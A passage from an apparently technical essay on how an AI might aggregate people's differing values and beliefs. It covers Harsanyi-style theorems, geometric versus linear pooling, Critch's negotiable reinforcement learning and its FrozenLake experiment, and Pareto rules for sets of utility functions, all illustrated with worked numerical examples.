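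The two linear answers differ because the first man had given the news a probability of 0.9 and the second had given it only 0.3. Updating the old average gives the first man's new beliefs three times as much weight as the second's, while averaging again after the news weights them equally. A linear group could avoid the conflict by averaging only once, but its beliefs would then depend on when it did so. If it averages again each time, it can't keep to its plans, and Dietrich points out that someone could exploit this by offering it a series of bets that are certain to lose money overall.

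His theorem uses three conditions:

- *Dynamic rationality.* When everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences are its old preferences updated on that fact.
- *Minimal Pareto.* If everyone has the same beliefs about every event, and everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
- *Continuity.* The group's preferences depend continuously on people's preferences.

If people's values stay fixed and there are at least three states, a rule that gives the group expected-utility preferences meets these conditions if and only if it adds utilities linearly and pools beliefs geometrically. If values can change, and each person's values differ enough from everyone else's, the weights can depend on people's values but not on their beliefs. The Pareto condition is weaker than the one Gilboa and colleagues use, because it applies only when people agree about everything, not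 just about the events that decide between the two options. Agreement about the harm from Brexit is therefore not enough for it to apply.

The part about beliefs follows from how odds behave. Suppose everyone learns that either state 1 or state 2 is true. This doesn't change anyone's odds between the two, and under dynamic rationality it doesn't change the group's odds either. So the group's odds between two states can depend only on people's odds between those two. The odds of state 1 against state 3 equal the odds of 1 against 2 multiplied by the odds of 2 against 3. The group's odds must multiply this way whatever people believe, and the only continuous formulas that guarantee this are products of powers of people's odds. Minimal Pareto makes the powers add up to 1, since otherwise the group would change a belief that everyone shares. With only two states, the multiplication rule adds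 no constraint, so linear pooling also satisfies the conditions.

Geometric pooling also has problems. Suppose Maya gives three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Tom gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both give state 1 a probability of 0.5, but geometric pooling with equal weights gives it 0.56. The group would rather bet on state 1 than against it, though Maya and Tom are each indifferent, which violates the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues. Dietrich conjectures that a rule can satisfy both their condition and his only if one person dictates the group's beliefs. The group's beliefs also depend on how finely it divides the possibilities. If it merges states 2 and 3, its probability for state 1 falls to 0.5. Dietrich replies that linear pooling has a similar problem in practice, because people revise their beliefs when someone points out new distinctions.

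One person can also veto a possibility by giving it zero probability. This is appropriate when the person has seen evidence against it, as Alice has, but not when they are merely stubborn. If an AI pooled a million people's opinions about what humanity would want on reflection, one person who was certain that reflection never changes anyone's mind could eliminate every other possibility. Dietrich's theorem assumes that at least one state has a positive probability for everyone, on the grounds that no rational person rules out the truth.

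Neither kind of pooling makes full use of separate evidence. If two people start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 60%, their combined evidence supports about 69%, but both methods leave the group at 60%.

### Separating disputed from undisputed uncertainty

Mongin and Pivato describe each state of the world as a pair (s, o). People may disagree about s, such as the weather, but they agree about o, such as a coin toss. Mongin and Pivato derive this agreement from conditions on how people and the group rank options when s or o is already known. Under these conditions, each person also treats s and o as independent. The payoffs in the model can be utilities, so s can also stand for a value hypothesis.

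They offer two compromises. The first keeps the ex ante Pareto principle in full and gives an option the value

Σᵢ Σₛ Σₒ pᵢ(s) q(o) uᵢ(s,o)

where uᵢ(s,o) is person i's utility from the option in that state. Everyone, including the group, uses the same probabilities q for the undisputed source. For the disputed source, this is the same sum that a group can use once it drops state-independence, so the group has no beliefs about s.

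The second respects unanimity only once s is settled. The group forms its own probabilities p for the disputed source and values an option at

Σₛ Σₒ p(s) q(o) Σᵢ rᵢuᵢ(s,o)

where the r's are positive weights. When Maya and Tom are each 60% sure of the hypothesis that suits them and dinner is worth 5.5 to each, the first rule chooses the concert. The second, with equal weights, chooses dinner, whatever probabilities the group uses.

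The first rule therefore still follows spurious unanimity. It also gives more weight to people who thought the true state more likely. Mongin and Pivato suggest this could reward good predictors, who presumably prepared better. But they add that poor predictors may have prepared badly and so need compensation. They also say that social ethics perhaps shouldn't depend on whose beliefs turned out to be right.

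The second rule avoids both spurious unanimity and the mistake in the card example, because nothing connects the group's p to anyone's beliefs. It also lets a group be 10% sure of something every member is 90% sure of. Mongin and Pivato concede that the rule doesn't fully solve the problem of complementary ignorance, but they prefer no answer to a wrong one. They also prove that adding more of the ex post criterion to the first rule, or more of the ex ante criterion to the second, would require everyone to have the same beliefs about s as well.

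### Separate answers for values and beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante argue that a group's utilities are an ethical matter and its beliefs an epistemic one, so there is no reason for one theorem to settle both. They want a Pareto condition that determines only the utilities and works even if people don't agree on any exact probabilities.

They use what the economist Mark Machina called almost-objective uncertainty. An example is the uncertainty about the later decimal digits of an unknown number between 0 and 1, such as Saturday's rainfall in inches if less than an inch falls. Maya and Tom may disagree about the first digit, since that depends on how wet the day is. But if their beliefs are reasonably smooth, both will give the tenth digit almost exactly a one-in-ten chance of being a 7. An option that yields the concert when the tenth digit is 0, 1 or 2, and the hike otherwise, is therefore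 very nearly a 30–70 lottery for both of them. Using later digits shrinks the remaining disagreement towards zero.

Their first condition applies only to these sequences of options. If everyone prefers one sequence to another once the digits are late enough, the group must not come to prefer the opposite. Given some minimal agreement about lotteries, the condition holds if and only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities with no negative weights. It doesn't restrict the group's beliefs. The result also covers people who have sets of probabilities instead of exact ones, and who differ in their attitudes to that imprecision. But the condition concerns limits, so no single real choice can violate it, and it lets the group ignore some people by giving them zero weight.

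The second condition, which concerns beliefs, applies to options with only two possible outcomes, when everybody, including the group, ranks those outcomes the same way. If everyone then prefers one option to another, the group must too. For people with exact probabilities, this makes the group's beliefs a weighted average of theirs but does not determine its utilities. However, the condition also applies to the card example, since Alice and Bob both want to win and each bet either wins or loses, so it would make the group bet on an ordinary card. Separating the two conditions is useful because an AI designer can avoid this result by accepting the first and rejecting the second.

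### Where outcomes end and gambles begin

Most of these rules begin by splitting people's preferences into beliefs about states and utilities for outcomes. *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild 2001) questions whether there is a fixed way to separate the two, because what looks like a utility at one level of detail is a mixture of beliefs and utilities at the next. In Hild's example, directors are deciding whether to build a factory in Europe. They can treat owning the factory as an outcome, but its value depends on exchange rates. They can include the exchange rate in the outcome, but the value of that outcome then depends on the stock market.

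Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, show that a group which combines people ex post may reverse its decision when it describes the same choice in more detail, and may go on reversing it. A case with two directors, A and B, shows how this can happen. The factory is worth 2 to each of them and not building is worth 0, so building wins with a total of 4. Now include the exchange rate, which turns the factory into the earlier bet with a loss of 25. A is 60% sure of a rise, which would bring A 20 and B −25, and B is 60% sure of a fall, which would do the reverse. Each director still expects 2, but the total is −5, so the group rejects the factory. Now include the stock market as well:

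| Exchange rate | Stock market | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Booms | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Rises | Slumps | 50 | −45 | 5 |
| Falls | Booms | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Falls | Slumps | −45 | 50 | 5 |

If the exchange rate rises, A gives a boom a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4. If it falls, their probabilities are reversed. A therefore still expects 20 from the factory after a rise and −25 after a fall, and B still expects the opposite. But the total is now 5 in every state, so the group builds the factory, even though neither director has changed their mind about anything.

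The ex ante method avoids this problem because it uses only the directors' expected utilities, which stay at 2 throughout. Hild considers this a strong point in its favour, though he admits that the method brings back the impossibility theorem. He also tests Isaac Levi's idea of evaluating each option with every person's utilities under every person's probabilities, and proves that this is stable only if it reduces to the ex ante method.

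The restricted Pareto principle also depends on how finely outcomes are described. When "the factory gets built" counts as an outcome, everyone agrees that deciding to build will certainly lead to it, so their shared preference for it counts. Once the outcomes include the exchange rate, the directors disagree about the odds and their preference no longer counts. Mongin and Pivato suggest that the argument supports the ex ante method only against a purely ex post one, and may even favour compromises like theirs. But the argument applies equally to their second compromise, which would also reject the factory at the second level of detail and accept it at the third.

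A better reply is to keep adding detail to the outcomes until no further fact would change anyone's utility. For a factory or a Saturday outing, the directors or the assistant can get close enough, because most details don't matter to anyone. It is much less clear that this works when the value of an outcome depends on further reflection. A value hypothesis might describe what Maya would want after a week's thought, but a year's thought could change her mind again, so her utility under that hypothesis is an average over the conclusions she might reach after a year.

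Suppose the assistant uses one set of probabilities for everyone and ranks plans by the expected minimum. The concert is worth 5 to each person on average, but a week's reflection would show that it is worth 9 to one of them and 1 to the other, with even odds as to which. Dinner looks certain to be worth 4 to each, but a year's reflection would show that it is worth 8 to one and 0 to the other, again with even odds. The year's reflection would not change the concert's values any further.

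| How far the assistant models reflection | Concert, expected minimum | Dinner, expected minimum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 4 | Concert |
| One week | 1 | 4 | Dinner |
| One year | 1 | 0 | Concert |

The flips in this case don't depend on disagreement about the odds, since only the assistant's probabilities are used. The ranking by total utility doesn't flip, because the concert totals 10 and dinner 8 at every depth. So Hild's objection doesn't apply to an AI that adds utilities on a common scale with a single set of probabilities. An AI can still flip if it adds utilities but uses people's differing beliefs, as the directors do, or if it gives priority to whoever does worse.

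If people's views eventually stop changing as they reflect, those final views are a natural place to stop modeling reflection. Yudkowsky's account doesn't guarantee that this will happen. If it doesn't, a designer who wants an ex post rule other than the sum has to choose how much reflection to model, and in the table that choice alone determines whether Maya and Tom go out or stay in.

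## Whose probabilities should the AI use?

An AI doesn't have to pool people's beliefs. It can apply its own probabilities to everyone's utilities, on the grounds that it knows more than they do. Or it can judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, on the grounds that people have to agree to the AI before anyone switches it on.

### The argument from superior knowledge

In the discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a reader asked about the later work on aggregation, which contains far more negative than positive results. Someone replied that disagreement about probabilities hardly matters for a well-designed AI, because it "could come up with a more accurate probability estimate than everyone else". Mennen's unanimity premise could then apply to the preferences people would have if they shared the AI's probabilities.

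If so, everyone's expected utilities come from one distribution, and Harsanyi's theorem applies again. In the example of Alice, Bob and the cake, at most one of them gains from the bet on the colour under any single probability of red. They therefore no longer both prefer the bet, and an AI that weights them equally splits the cake. The AI acts like a doctor who, when Ron wants the useless drug B, relies on her own opinion of the drug instead of averaging it with his.

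However, this changes what the unanimity premise protects. Mennen argued against other objectives because they would sometimes make an AI act against the wishes of everyone it serves. An AI that splits the cake does the same, since the actual Alice and Bob both want the bet. Anyone defending that AI has to say that what counts is what Alice and Bob would want if they had the AI's information. That is easy to accept when the disagreement is about the colour of a cake, which anyone can check.

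The AI's advantage is harder to accept where nobody can check it. Another commenter called an accurate probability estimate "a bit of oxymoron" except for things like a die that bounces enough times. That is too strong as a general claim, because we can tell good weather forecasters from bad ones by their records, without any theory of what makes a probability objective. But we can only judge a record against outcomes, and nobody has observed what humanity would conclude after a century of reflection. The AI's advantage is therefore easiest to establish for ordinary facts and hardest for value hypotheses.

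### Would idealized people share their priors?

A more hesitant reply in the same thread was that the matter probably depends on what priors are and whether people have the same ones. A prior is the probability distribution a person starts from before taking in the evidence, and a Bayesian, as the term is used here, revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. LessWrong's *Aumann's agreement theorem* summarizes the classic result that two Bayesians who share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities must have the same probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probabilities, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

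Two people with different priors can know everything the AI knows and still disagree. Suppose Alice starts with odds of 9 to 1 that reflection makes people more tolerant, and Bob starts with odds of 1 to 9. They then learn all the AI's evidence, which both consider three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Alice's odds rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%, and Bob's rise to 1 to 3, or 25%.

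The economist Robin Hanson thinks rational people would not end up with different priors. He argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that people with different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from, and he returns to that paper in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. If Alice and Bob both accept that her optimism and his pessimism are accidents of upbringing, with no connection to the truth, it is hard to see why either should keep trusting their own prior.

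Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is much less optimistic. In an interview with Filan (2020), he calls the assumption of a common prior extremely unrealistic, since people get their priors from their genes and culture before they have dealt with many outsiders. He also doubts that people who disagree usually know what they disagree about. Two people arguing over whether we need privacy from AI systems may get as far as predicting whether people would be distressed without it, but not notice that they mean different things by "distressed". In his experience, talking for longer always uncovers a confusion like this or a difference in information.

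This last observation helps the argument from superior knowledge, because idealization includes a lot of talking. Filan adds that people might reason their way to better priors. Critch answers that doing so makes someone a different Bayesian, and that AI governance shouldn't treat people as Bayesians at all, since they change their minds just by thinking. Aumann's theorem doesn't imply that such changes would lead everyone to the same priors. Mongin (2016) considers "ideally reflective individuals" who can give reasons for their preferences, and finds that spurious unanimity arises among them too.

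If idealized people would keep different priors, the AI's probabilities combine excellent evidence with one more prior, which somebody has to justify to people who don't share it. The AI could instead decline to pick a single prior. Kurata and Nakamura restrict their unanimity principle to exclude spurious agreement, then characterize rules under which the group keeps every combination of plausible priors. An AI that followed such a rule wouldn't favour anyone's prior, but the more distributions it kept, the more often it would be unable to rank two options.

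### What people would agree to beforehand

Appealing to the AI's superior knowledge is unlikely to persuade people who don't yet accept that it has such knowledge. Two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI together, or a couple choosing a household robot, must rely on their current beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) starts from such cases. If the parties can't agree on what the AI will do, each may build its own, and nations that do so may race each other and neglect safety.

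Critch therefore looks for Pareto optimal policies. A policy specifies what the machine does after any sequence of observations. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives both parties a higher expected utility, with each party's expected utility calculated from its own beliefs. He assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own any further in light of them.

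The derivation starts with mixing. The machine can draw a random number at the outset and use it to pick a policy. If one policy gives the parties expected utilities of (10, 2) and another gives (4, 8), a fair draw between them gives (7, 5). The achievable pairs therefore form a convex set, and any point on the upper edge of a convex set maximizes some weighted sum. So a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some weights a₁ and a₂ that add up to 1 and aren't negative, it maximizes

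a₁ × (party 1's expected utility by its own beliefs) + a₂ × (party 2's expected utility by its own beliefs)

Now break each expected utility down by what the machine might observe. Let pᵢ(o) be the probability that party i gives to observation o. Let Vᵢ(o,x) be the utility that party i, going by its own beliefs, would expect if the machine saw o and then did x. Party i's expected utility at the outset is the sum of pᵢ(o)Vᵢ(o,x) over all the observations, where x is whatever the policy prescribes for each. Since the machine can choose a different x for each o, it should choose the x that maximizes

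a₁p₁(o)V₁(o,x) + a₂p₂(o)V₂(o,x)

So the machine has to evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine actually saw. For a longer history, o is the whole sequence of observations, its probability is conditional on the machine's past actions, and V assumes that the machine will follow the policy from then on. Critch's theorem states this as a recursion, solved backwards from the last step.

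Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives each observation a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.4. Each observation multiplies the ratio of their weights by 1.5:

| Observations so far | Ratio of weights | Better predictor's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.375 to 1 | 77% |
| 10 | about 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 20 | about 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

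If the parties share the same beliefs, p₁(o) and p₂(o) are always equal and the ratio never changes, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights miss possible gains. With a fixed weight of r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to him scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The machine splits the cake if r is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives the whole cake to the same person whatever colour it sees. At the borderline values, the machine is indifferent and could let the colour break the tie, but Critch finds that one of the two still expects at most 20. If the weights instead start equal and shift with the evidence, seeing red raises Alice's weight to 90%, so she gets the whole cake, and seeing green does the same for Bob. Before the colour is seen, each expects 27.

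The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a machine serving party 1 and ignoring party 2 is also Pareto optimal, though no nation would agree to be party 2.

In his proof, Critch imagines a coin that determines both whose beliefs are true and whose utility is the correct one to maximize. A machine that is unsure how the coin landed, and updates on its observations, behaves exactly like a Pareto-optimal one. He suggests that people who compromise between several outlooks in this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question. Because of this resemblance, the designer of an AI that also has value hypotheses could mistake the number a₁p₁(o) for the probability that party 1's values are right. That number is partly the result of bargaining, and observing the color of a cake can raise it.

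### The frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a machine of this kind and ran it in FrozenLake, a small simulated grid on which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. Their version has two goals and two parties. Party 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to a neighbouring square it wasn't aiming for.

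In the run where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success counted slightly in favour of party 1, which had given it a probability of 1 against party 2's 0.8. After eight successes, the ratio of party 1's weight to party 2's had grown about sixfold, and at the ninth frame the agent turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the same agent's first move failed. Party 1 had given failure a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored that weight, because anything multiplied by zero stays zero.

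Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing party's expected reward at each position in the run, using 100 simulations in the world that party believed in. Party 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. Party 1's collapsed after one move. Desai and colleagues worry that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test this worry, because a simulated party can't leave.

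### A bet that someone has to lose

Critch calls such a machine a bet-settling device. The best argument that the bet is fair is that both parties accept it willingly, each knowing exactly what the other believes. But they accept it because their beliefs conflict, so at least one of them is wrong. Before their first observation, each of the two parties above expects its share of the weight to rise from 50% to 52% on average, so their expected shares of control add up to 104%.

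For this reason Gilboa and colleagues find a Pareto improvement less compelling when people's beliefs differ. The cake bet fails their test, since no shared belief about the colour would justify it for both people. Critch doesn't recommend the shift of weights. He told Filan that the paper "is not normative" and that a lot of bad outcomes follow from the dynamics it describes. He added that anyone who aims for cooperation without also aiming for fairness may end up exploiting people's differences in belief.

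Abram Demski compares the result with Hanson's futarchy in his essay *Complete Class* (2018). Under futarchy, citizens vote on goals and bet money on which policies will achieve them, so a bad forecaster loses money but keeps an equal vote. In Critch's framework, people bet their votes, which Demski thinks is harsher than any system of government we would want. A reader asked whether someone's unusual preferences would end up ignored if that person also had crazy beliefs, and the reply was yes.

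The reply also gave what it called the libertarian defence, that nobody has the right to stop people from betting away their influence. It argued that people would look for ways around any rule against this, and that giving new influence to those who had lost theirs would weaken the incentive to bet sensibly. Against this defence, the reply suggested that someone who gets nothing from the system has no reason to cooperate with it.

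How much the worse predictor loses depends partly on what the AI is deciding. If it is dividing a resource, and each party's utility is the logarithm of its share, the best division gives each party a share equal to its share of the weight. The worse predictor then still gets 23% after three observations, but just under 2% after ten. If the AI has to choose one plan for everyone, the worse predictor may get nothing once the weights pass some threshold. In either case, the formula keeps one running total for each party, so bad predictions about one subject, such as the weather, reduce a party's influence over every subject, including schools.

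The libertarian defence is also weaker when people's errors aren't their fault. Critch notes in the interview that people with less education have different priors. They would start with worse predictions and lose influence to better-educated people. His paper treats part of this as an open problem. If Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't, she should want to learn from him before betting against him, and might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. The theorem applies only once all such trading is over, and few real negotiations reach that point.

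A designer could set a floor so that no party's weight ever falls below, say, 10%. The theorem implies that both parties would usually have preferred some other policy at the outset. But that preference rests on the same disagreement that made the bet attractive, and parties who have each considered that they might be wrong may want the floor.

### When each side expects reflection to vindicate it

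People can also bet on the result of reflection, a case that the negotiable reinforcement learning papers don't discuss. Suppose groups A and B want different policies. Each is 90% sure that reflection would bring everyone round to its own side. Each group's own policy is worth 10 to it, the other group's policy is worth 0, and a compromise is worth 7 to both. The AI can find out which side reflection favours and adopt that side's policy. Judged by the values the groups have today, the case looks like this:

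| | Reflection favours A | Reflection favours B | Expected utility by own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility from following reflection | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B's utility from following reflection | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total from following reflection | 10 | 10 | |
| Total from the compromise | 14 | 14 | 7 each |

Both groups would vote to launch an AI that follows reflection, and a Pareto-optimal machine with equal starting weights would follow it. An AI that used its own probabilities and fixed, equal weights would choose the compromise regardless of what it expected reflection to show. Judged by today's values, this case therefore has the same structure as the cake bet.

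The conclusion changes if the AI should count the groups' idealized preferences and both groups are right that everyone would converge. Each group would then get 10 from following reflection, whichever side it favours, for a total of 20. This includes the group that would change its mind, since it would come to agree with the result. The AI should follow reflection whether it uses its own probabilities or theirs, and the shift of weights makes no difference because the groups' idealized preferences agree.

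The troubling case is the one in between, where reflection would win over most of B but never convince a minority. If B entered the bargain as a single party, its weight falls when the evidence favors A, and the minority loses influence too. The AI then stops serving what the minority would want, even though they were wrong only about what other people would come to think.

Group B could also lose the bet despite being right about what people would conclude on reflection. The weights depend on how well each party predicted the machine's inputs, which here are the AI's estimates of those conclusions. If the AI's estimation method leans towards A's way of thinking, B loses weight. Group B should therefore ask how the AI will make these estimates before agreeing to let the result decide anything.

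### Consent at launch, judgement afterwards

Alice and Bob's agreement gives their robot a claim to legitimacy on the day they switch it on, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will choose well once it has seen the cake. When the cake turns out to be red, both of them know it, so their beliefs about it no longer differ. Giving Alice all of it then produces a total of 30, when 40 was available. Bob would like to renegotiate, but Alice will hold him to the deal. An addendum to *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 essay on trading off several values, credits Wei Dai and other commenters with the general point that whether a policy seems to be an improvement for every value depends on your beliefs, so a policy that seems like one today may not have seemed like one yesterday. The essay leaves open whether past or present beliefs should decide.

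Someone who loses a fair coin toss has also agreed to a risk, but both sides knew the odds, whereas Bob agreed because he was 90% sure of something false. The shift of weights is therefore awkward for an AI that is supposed to serve idealized preferences. The reason for not simply following Ron's request for drug B was that a false belief about medicine shouldn't harm his health. That principle makes it hard to justify caring less about what Bob wants because he had a false belief about a cake.

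The bet still has a strong practical case when the alternative is conflict. Suppose that if negotiations fail, Alice and Bob will fight over the cake, and each is 80% sure of winning all of it. Each expects 0.8 × 30 = 24 from fighting. Neither will accept an even split worth 20, but both will accept the bet worth 27. If each were only 60% sure of winning, they would expect 18 from a fight, and the even split would be enough. So the designers could have the AI use its own probabilities and fixed weights by default, and let the parties bet against each other only as much as needed for each to prefer the agreement to its fallback.

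Critch argues for a fully Pareto-optimal policy because neither side knows exactly how well the other would do alone, so any gain left unused might have persuaded someone to cooperate. Asking the parties doesn't solve this, because each has an incentive to exaggerate its fallback. In his 2017 paper, he lists this among the problems that a workable negotiation scheme would still have to solve.

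## Acting only where the possible values agree

An AI that can't defend its probabilities for people's idealized values could try to do without probabilities. It would keep a set of possible utility functions for each person, and conclude that the person prefers one plan to another only if every function in the set ranks the first higher. If the functions disagree, it would treat the person as undecided, as people in Bewley's model are when their beliefs disagree about which option is better.

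In the Saturday plan, one function in Maya's set gives the concert 10 and the hike 0, and another does the reverse. Both give dinner 4. She is undecided between the concert and dinner, and so is Tom. But a fair coin toss between the concert and the hike is worth 5 to each of them under either function, so the assistant can conclude that both prefer the toss to dinner. It doesn't need probabilities for who was being polite. It also doesn't need to put Maya's two functions on a common scale, because it only compares numbers from the same function.

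### CEV's rules for acting under spread

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) contains an informal version of this idea. Yudkowsky wants the AI to wait and leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. Where the AI does act, it needs more agreement the more narrowly it steers the future, so preventing a few specific futures takes less agreement than bringing about a specific one. Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken a call to act faster than they weaken a call to stop.

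He gives the example of an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would hugely value cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He writes that this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify preventing anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Expected value supports the second piece of advice but not the first. Suppose a year full of cheesecake is worth 1,000 if the distant selves would value it and −10 if they wouldn't. If there is an 80% chance that they would, its expected value is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 10 = 798, so the AI should bake. It should bake even if the chance is only 2%, since 0.02 × 1,000 − 0.98 × 10 = 10.2. The result depends mostly on the 1,000, and the vNM theorem doesn't fix its size relative to the 10. These sizes don't matter under a rule that requires the hypotheses to agree. Baking is good under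 one hypothesis and bad under the other, so the AI doesn't bake.

Strict agreement doesn't reproduce all of Yudkowsky's advice, however. To protect cheesecakes, the AI must interfere with people who want to throw them away, which is a small loss if cheesecake has no special value, so the hypotheses disagree about protection too. Yudkowsky's rule still allows protection because he sets a lower threshold for "stop" than for "do this", so an 80% chance can be enough for "stop" but not for "do this".

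He adds that when spread and muddle are too high, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

In Arbital's later account, the AI ignores matters on which people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere. If people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclipping and leave the toppings alone. The account also predicts that a small minority that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could prevent it, because few other people would gain much from it. Leaving pizza toppings alone works well because everyone can order their own, but Maya and Tom have to share their Saturday, so if the assistant leaves that alone, they still have to settle it between themselves.

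### Harsanyi's theorem with sets of utilities

What does the Pareto principle require of a group whose members may be undecided? Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop the vNM condition that a person can compare any two lotteries. They keep the other conditions, with slightly stronger continuity. Earlier work had shown that preferences of this kind always correspond to a convex set of utility functions. The person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q if and only if

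Σₓ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σₓ q(x)u(x) for every u in the set

Danan and colleagues give two reasons for using such sets. People may be unable to rank some options, or they may have complete preferences that an observer can only partly identify. The second reason applies to an AI that is unsure what Maya would want.

The group has a set of utility functions too. Suppose that whenever everyone finds p at least as good as q, the group must as well. Given a technical condition on the sets, this holds if and only if every function G in the group's set has the form

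G(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + a constant

where each uᵢ comes from person i's set and no weight is negative.

It is not enough for the group to be indifferent whenever all its members are. In an example from the paper, A values outcome x at 1, while B may value it at 1 or −1. The indifference condition allows a group objective that adds A's function to twice B's first function and subtracts B's second, which gives x a score of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. This objective counts x as better both because B might like it and because B might dislike it. It satisfies the condition only because no two different lotteries leave both A and B indifferent.

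For the Saturday plan, give Maya and Tom weights of 1 and take one function from each person's set:

| Who was being polite | Concert | Hike | Dinner | Coin toss between concert and hike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Only Maya | 20 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Only Tom | 0 | 20 | 8 | 10 |

If the assistant keeps all four rows, it ranks the toss above dinner and leaves the concert and dinner unranked. If it keeps only the first two, it ranks the concert above dinner. Both choices satisfy the theorem. Taking expected values does too, because the sets are convex, so Maya's includes the average of her two functions and Tom's includes the average of his. The theorem therefore permits caution but doesn't require it. As Danan and colleagues point out, a group can have a complete ranking even if all its members are undecided about something. It can also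 be undecided when every member has a complete ranking, if it hasn't settled how much weight to give each member.

The weights can also depend on which functions the group uses. In another of their examples, A gets a weight of three quarters when the group uses one of B's functions and one quarter when it uses the other. A condition like Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives would make the weights independent of the functions, but it would also force the group to keep every combination. Danan and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition could let the group discard some combinations while keeping the weights independent. Among the rules that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2013) consider in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, the utilitarian ones leave the group's utilities least indeterminate. Even these rules don't always yield a single utility function,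 so adding utilities doesn't guarantee a definite ranking.

### When everyone reserves judgement

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add Pareto*, the principle that caused trouble when people had sets of beliefs. It requires that if nobody finds p at least as good as q, the group doesn't either. They also assume that there are two outcomes that every function in every person's set ranks in the same order, such as having dinner and spending a Saturday stuck in a lift.

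The ordinary Pareto principle requires each of the group's functions to come from some combination of people's functions. Pareto* requires each combination to supply at least one of the group's functions, so the group can't discard any combination. If everyone has the same set of functions, the two principles together require the group to have that set too. The ordinary principle alone would let the group ignore possibilities that all its members take seriously.

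In the table, neither Maya nor Tom finds the concert at least as good as dinner, because each might hate the concert. Under Pareto*, the assistant therefore cannot rank the concert at least as high as dinner, and it must keep the last row.

This is a mistake if the assistant knows, as it did in the original plan, that either both were being polite or neither was. That rules out the last two rows, and the concert beats dinner by 10 to 8 in the other two. Pareto* still forbids the ranking because it depends only on each person's set separately, not on how their values are related.

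So the order of the steps matters again, even though the assistant adds utilities. When it had probabilities, the sum gave the same ranking in either order. Without them, if the assistant first works out what each person definitely prefers and then combines across people under Pareto*, it leaves the concert and dinner unranked. If it first adds utilities under each value hypothesis and then checks whether the hypotheses agree, it ranks the concert above dinner. An assistant with good evidence about how Maya's and Tom's values are related should add first, because the other order ignores that evidence.

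### Caution and the value of waiting

An AI that maximizes expected value already has some reason to leave its options open, without any new rule. Suppose an act is worth +10 under one hypothesis and −12 under another, the two are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting now has an expected value of −1. If the AI can find out which hypothesis is true before it decides, it will act only in the good case, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The AI will therefore wait if the delay loses less than 5 in value.

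The AI may wait even when acting now is better than never acting. If an act is equally likely to be worth +12 or −10, acting now has an expected value of +1. Learning the value first, and acting only if it is +12, has an expected value of 6 minus the value lost through delay. The AI therefore waits if waiting loses less than 5.

The two approaches give different answers when the AI can't learn any more. Expected value then recommends the second act, while a rule that requires agreement still forbids it. Caution needs a separate defence only where it goes beyond what expected value recommends, as it does here and in the cheesecake case. If the AI in the cheesecake case knew what the distant selves would value, it could avoid the 20% chance of losing 10, which would raise the expected value of each year from 798 to 800. But if it had to wait a year to find out, it would take 399 years to make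 up the loss.

Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, distinguishes putting off a decision because more information may come later from putting it off because one isn't sure enough to decide now. In his model, which concerns uncertain beliefs, a person decides if one option is best under every probability distribution that the stakes require them to consider. Otherwise, they defer unless deferring costs more than deciding while unsure, in which case they act on their best guess. When more information is on the way, Hill adds its value to the cost of deciding while unsure. If the information is worth 5 and the cost of deciding while unsure is 3 for the second act, the AI should wait as long as the delay costs less than 8.

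Hill treats the extra cost as psychological. It could explain why investors pay a fund manager whose information isn't worth the fee, or why people consult horoscopes before a hard decision. But an AI's designers have no reason to copy human discomfort, so they need another justification for the 3.

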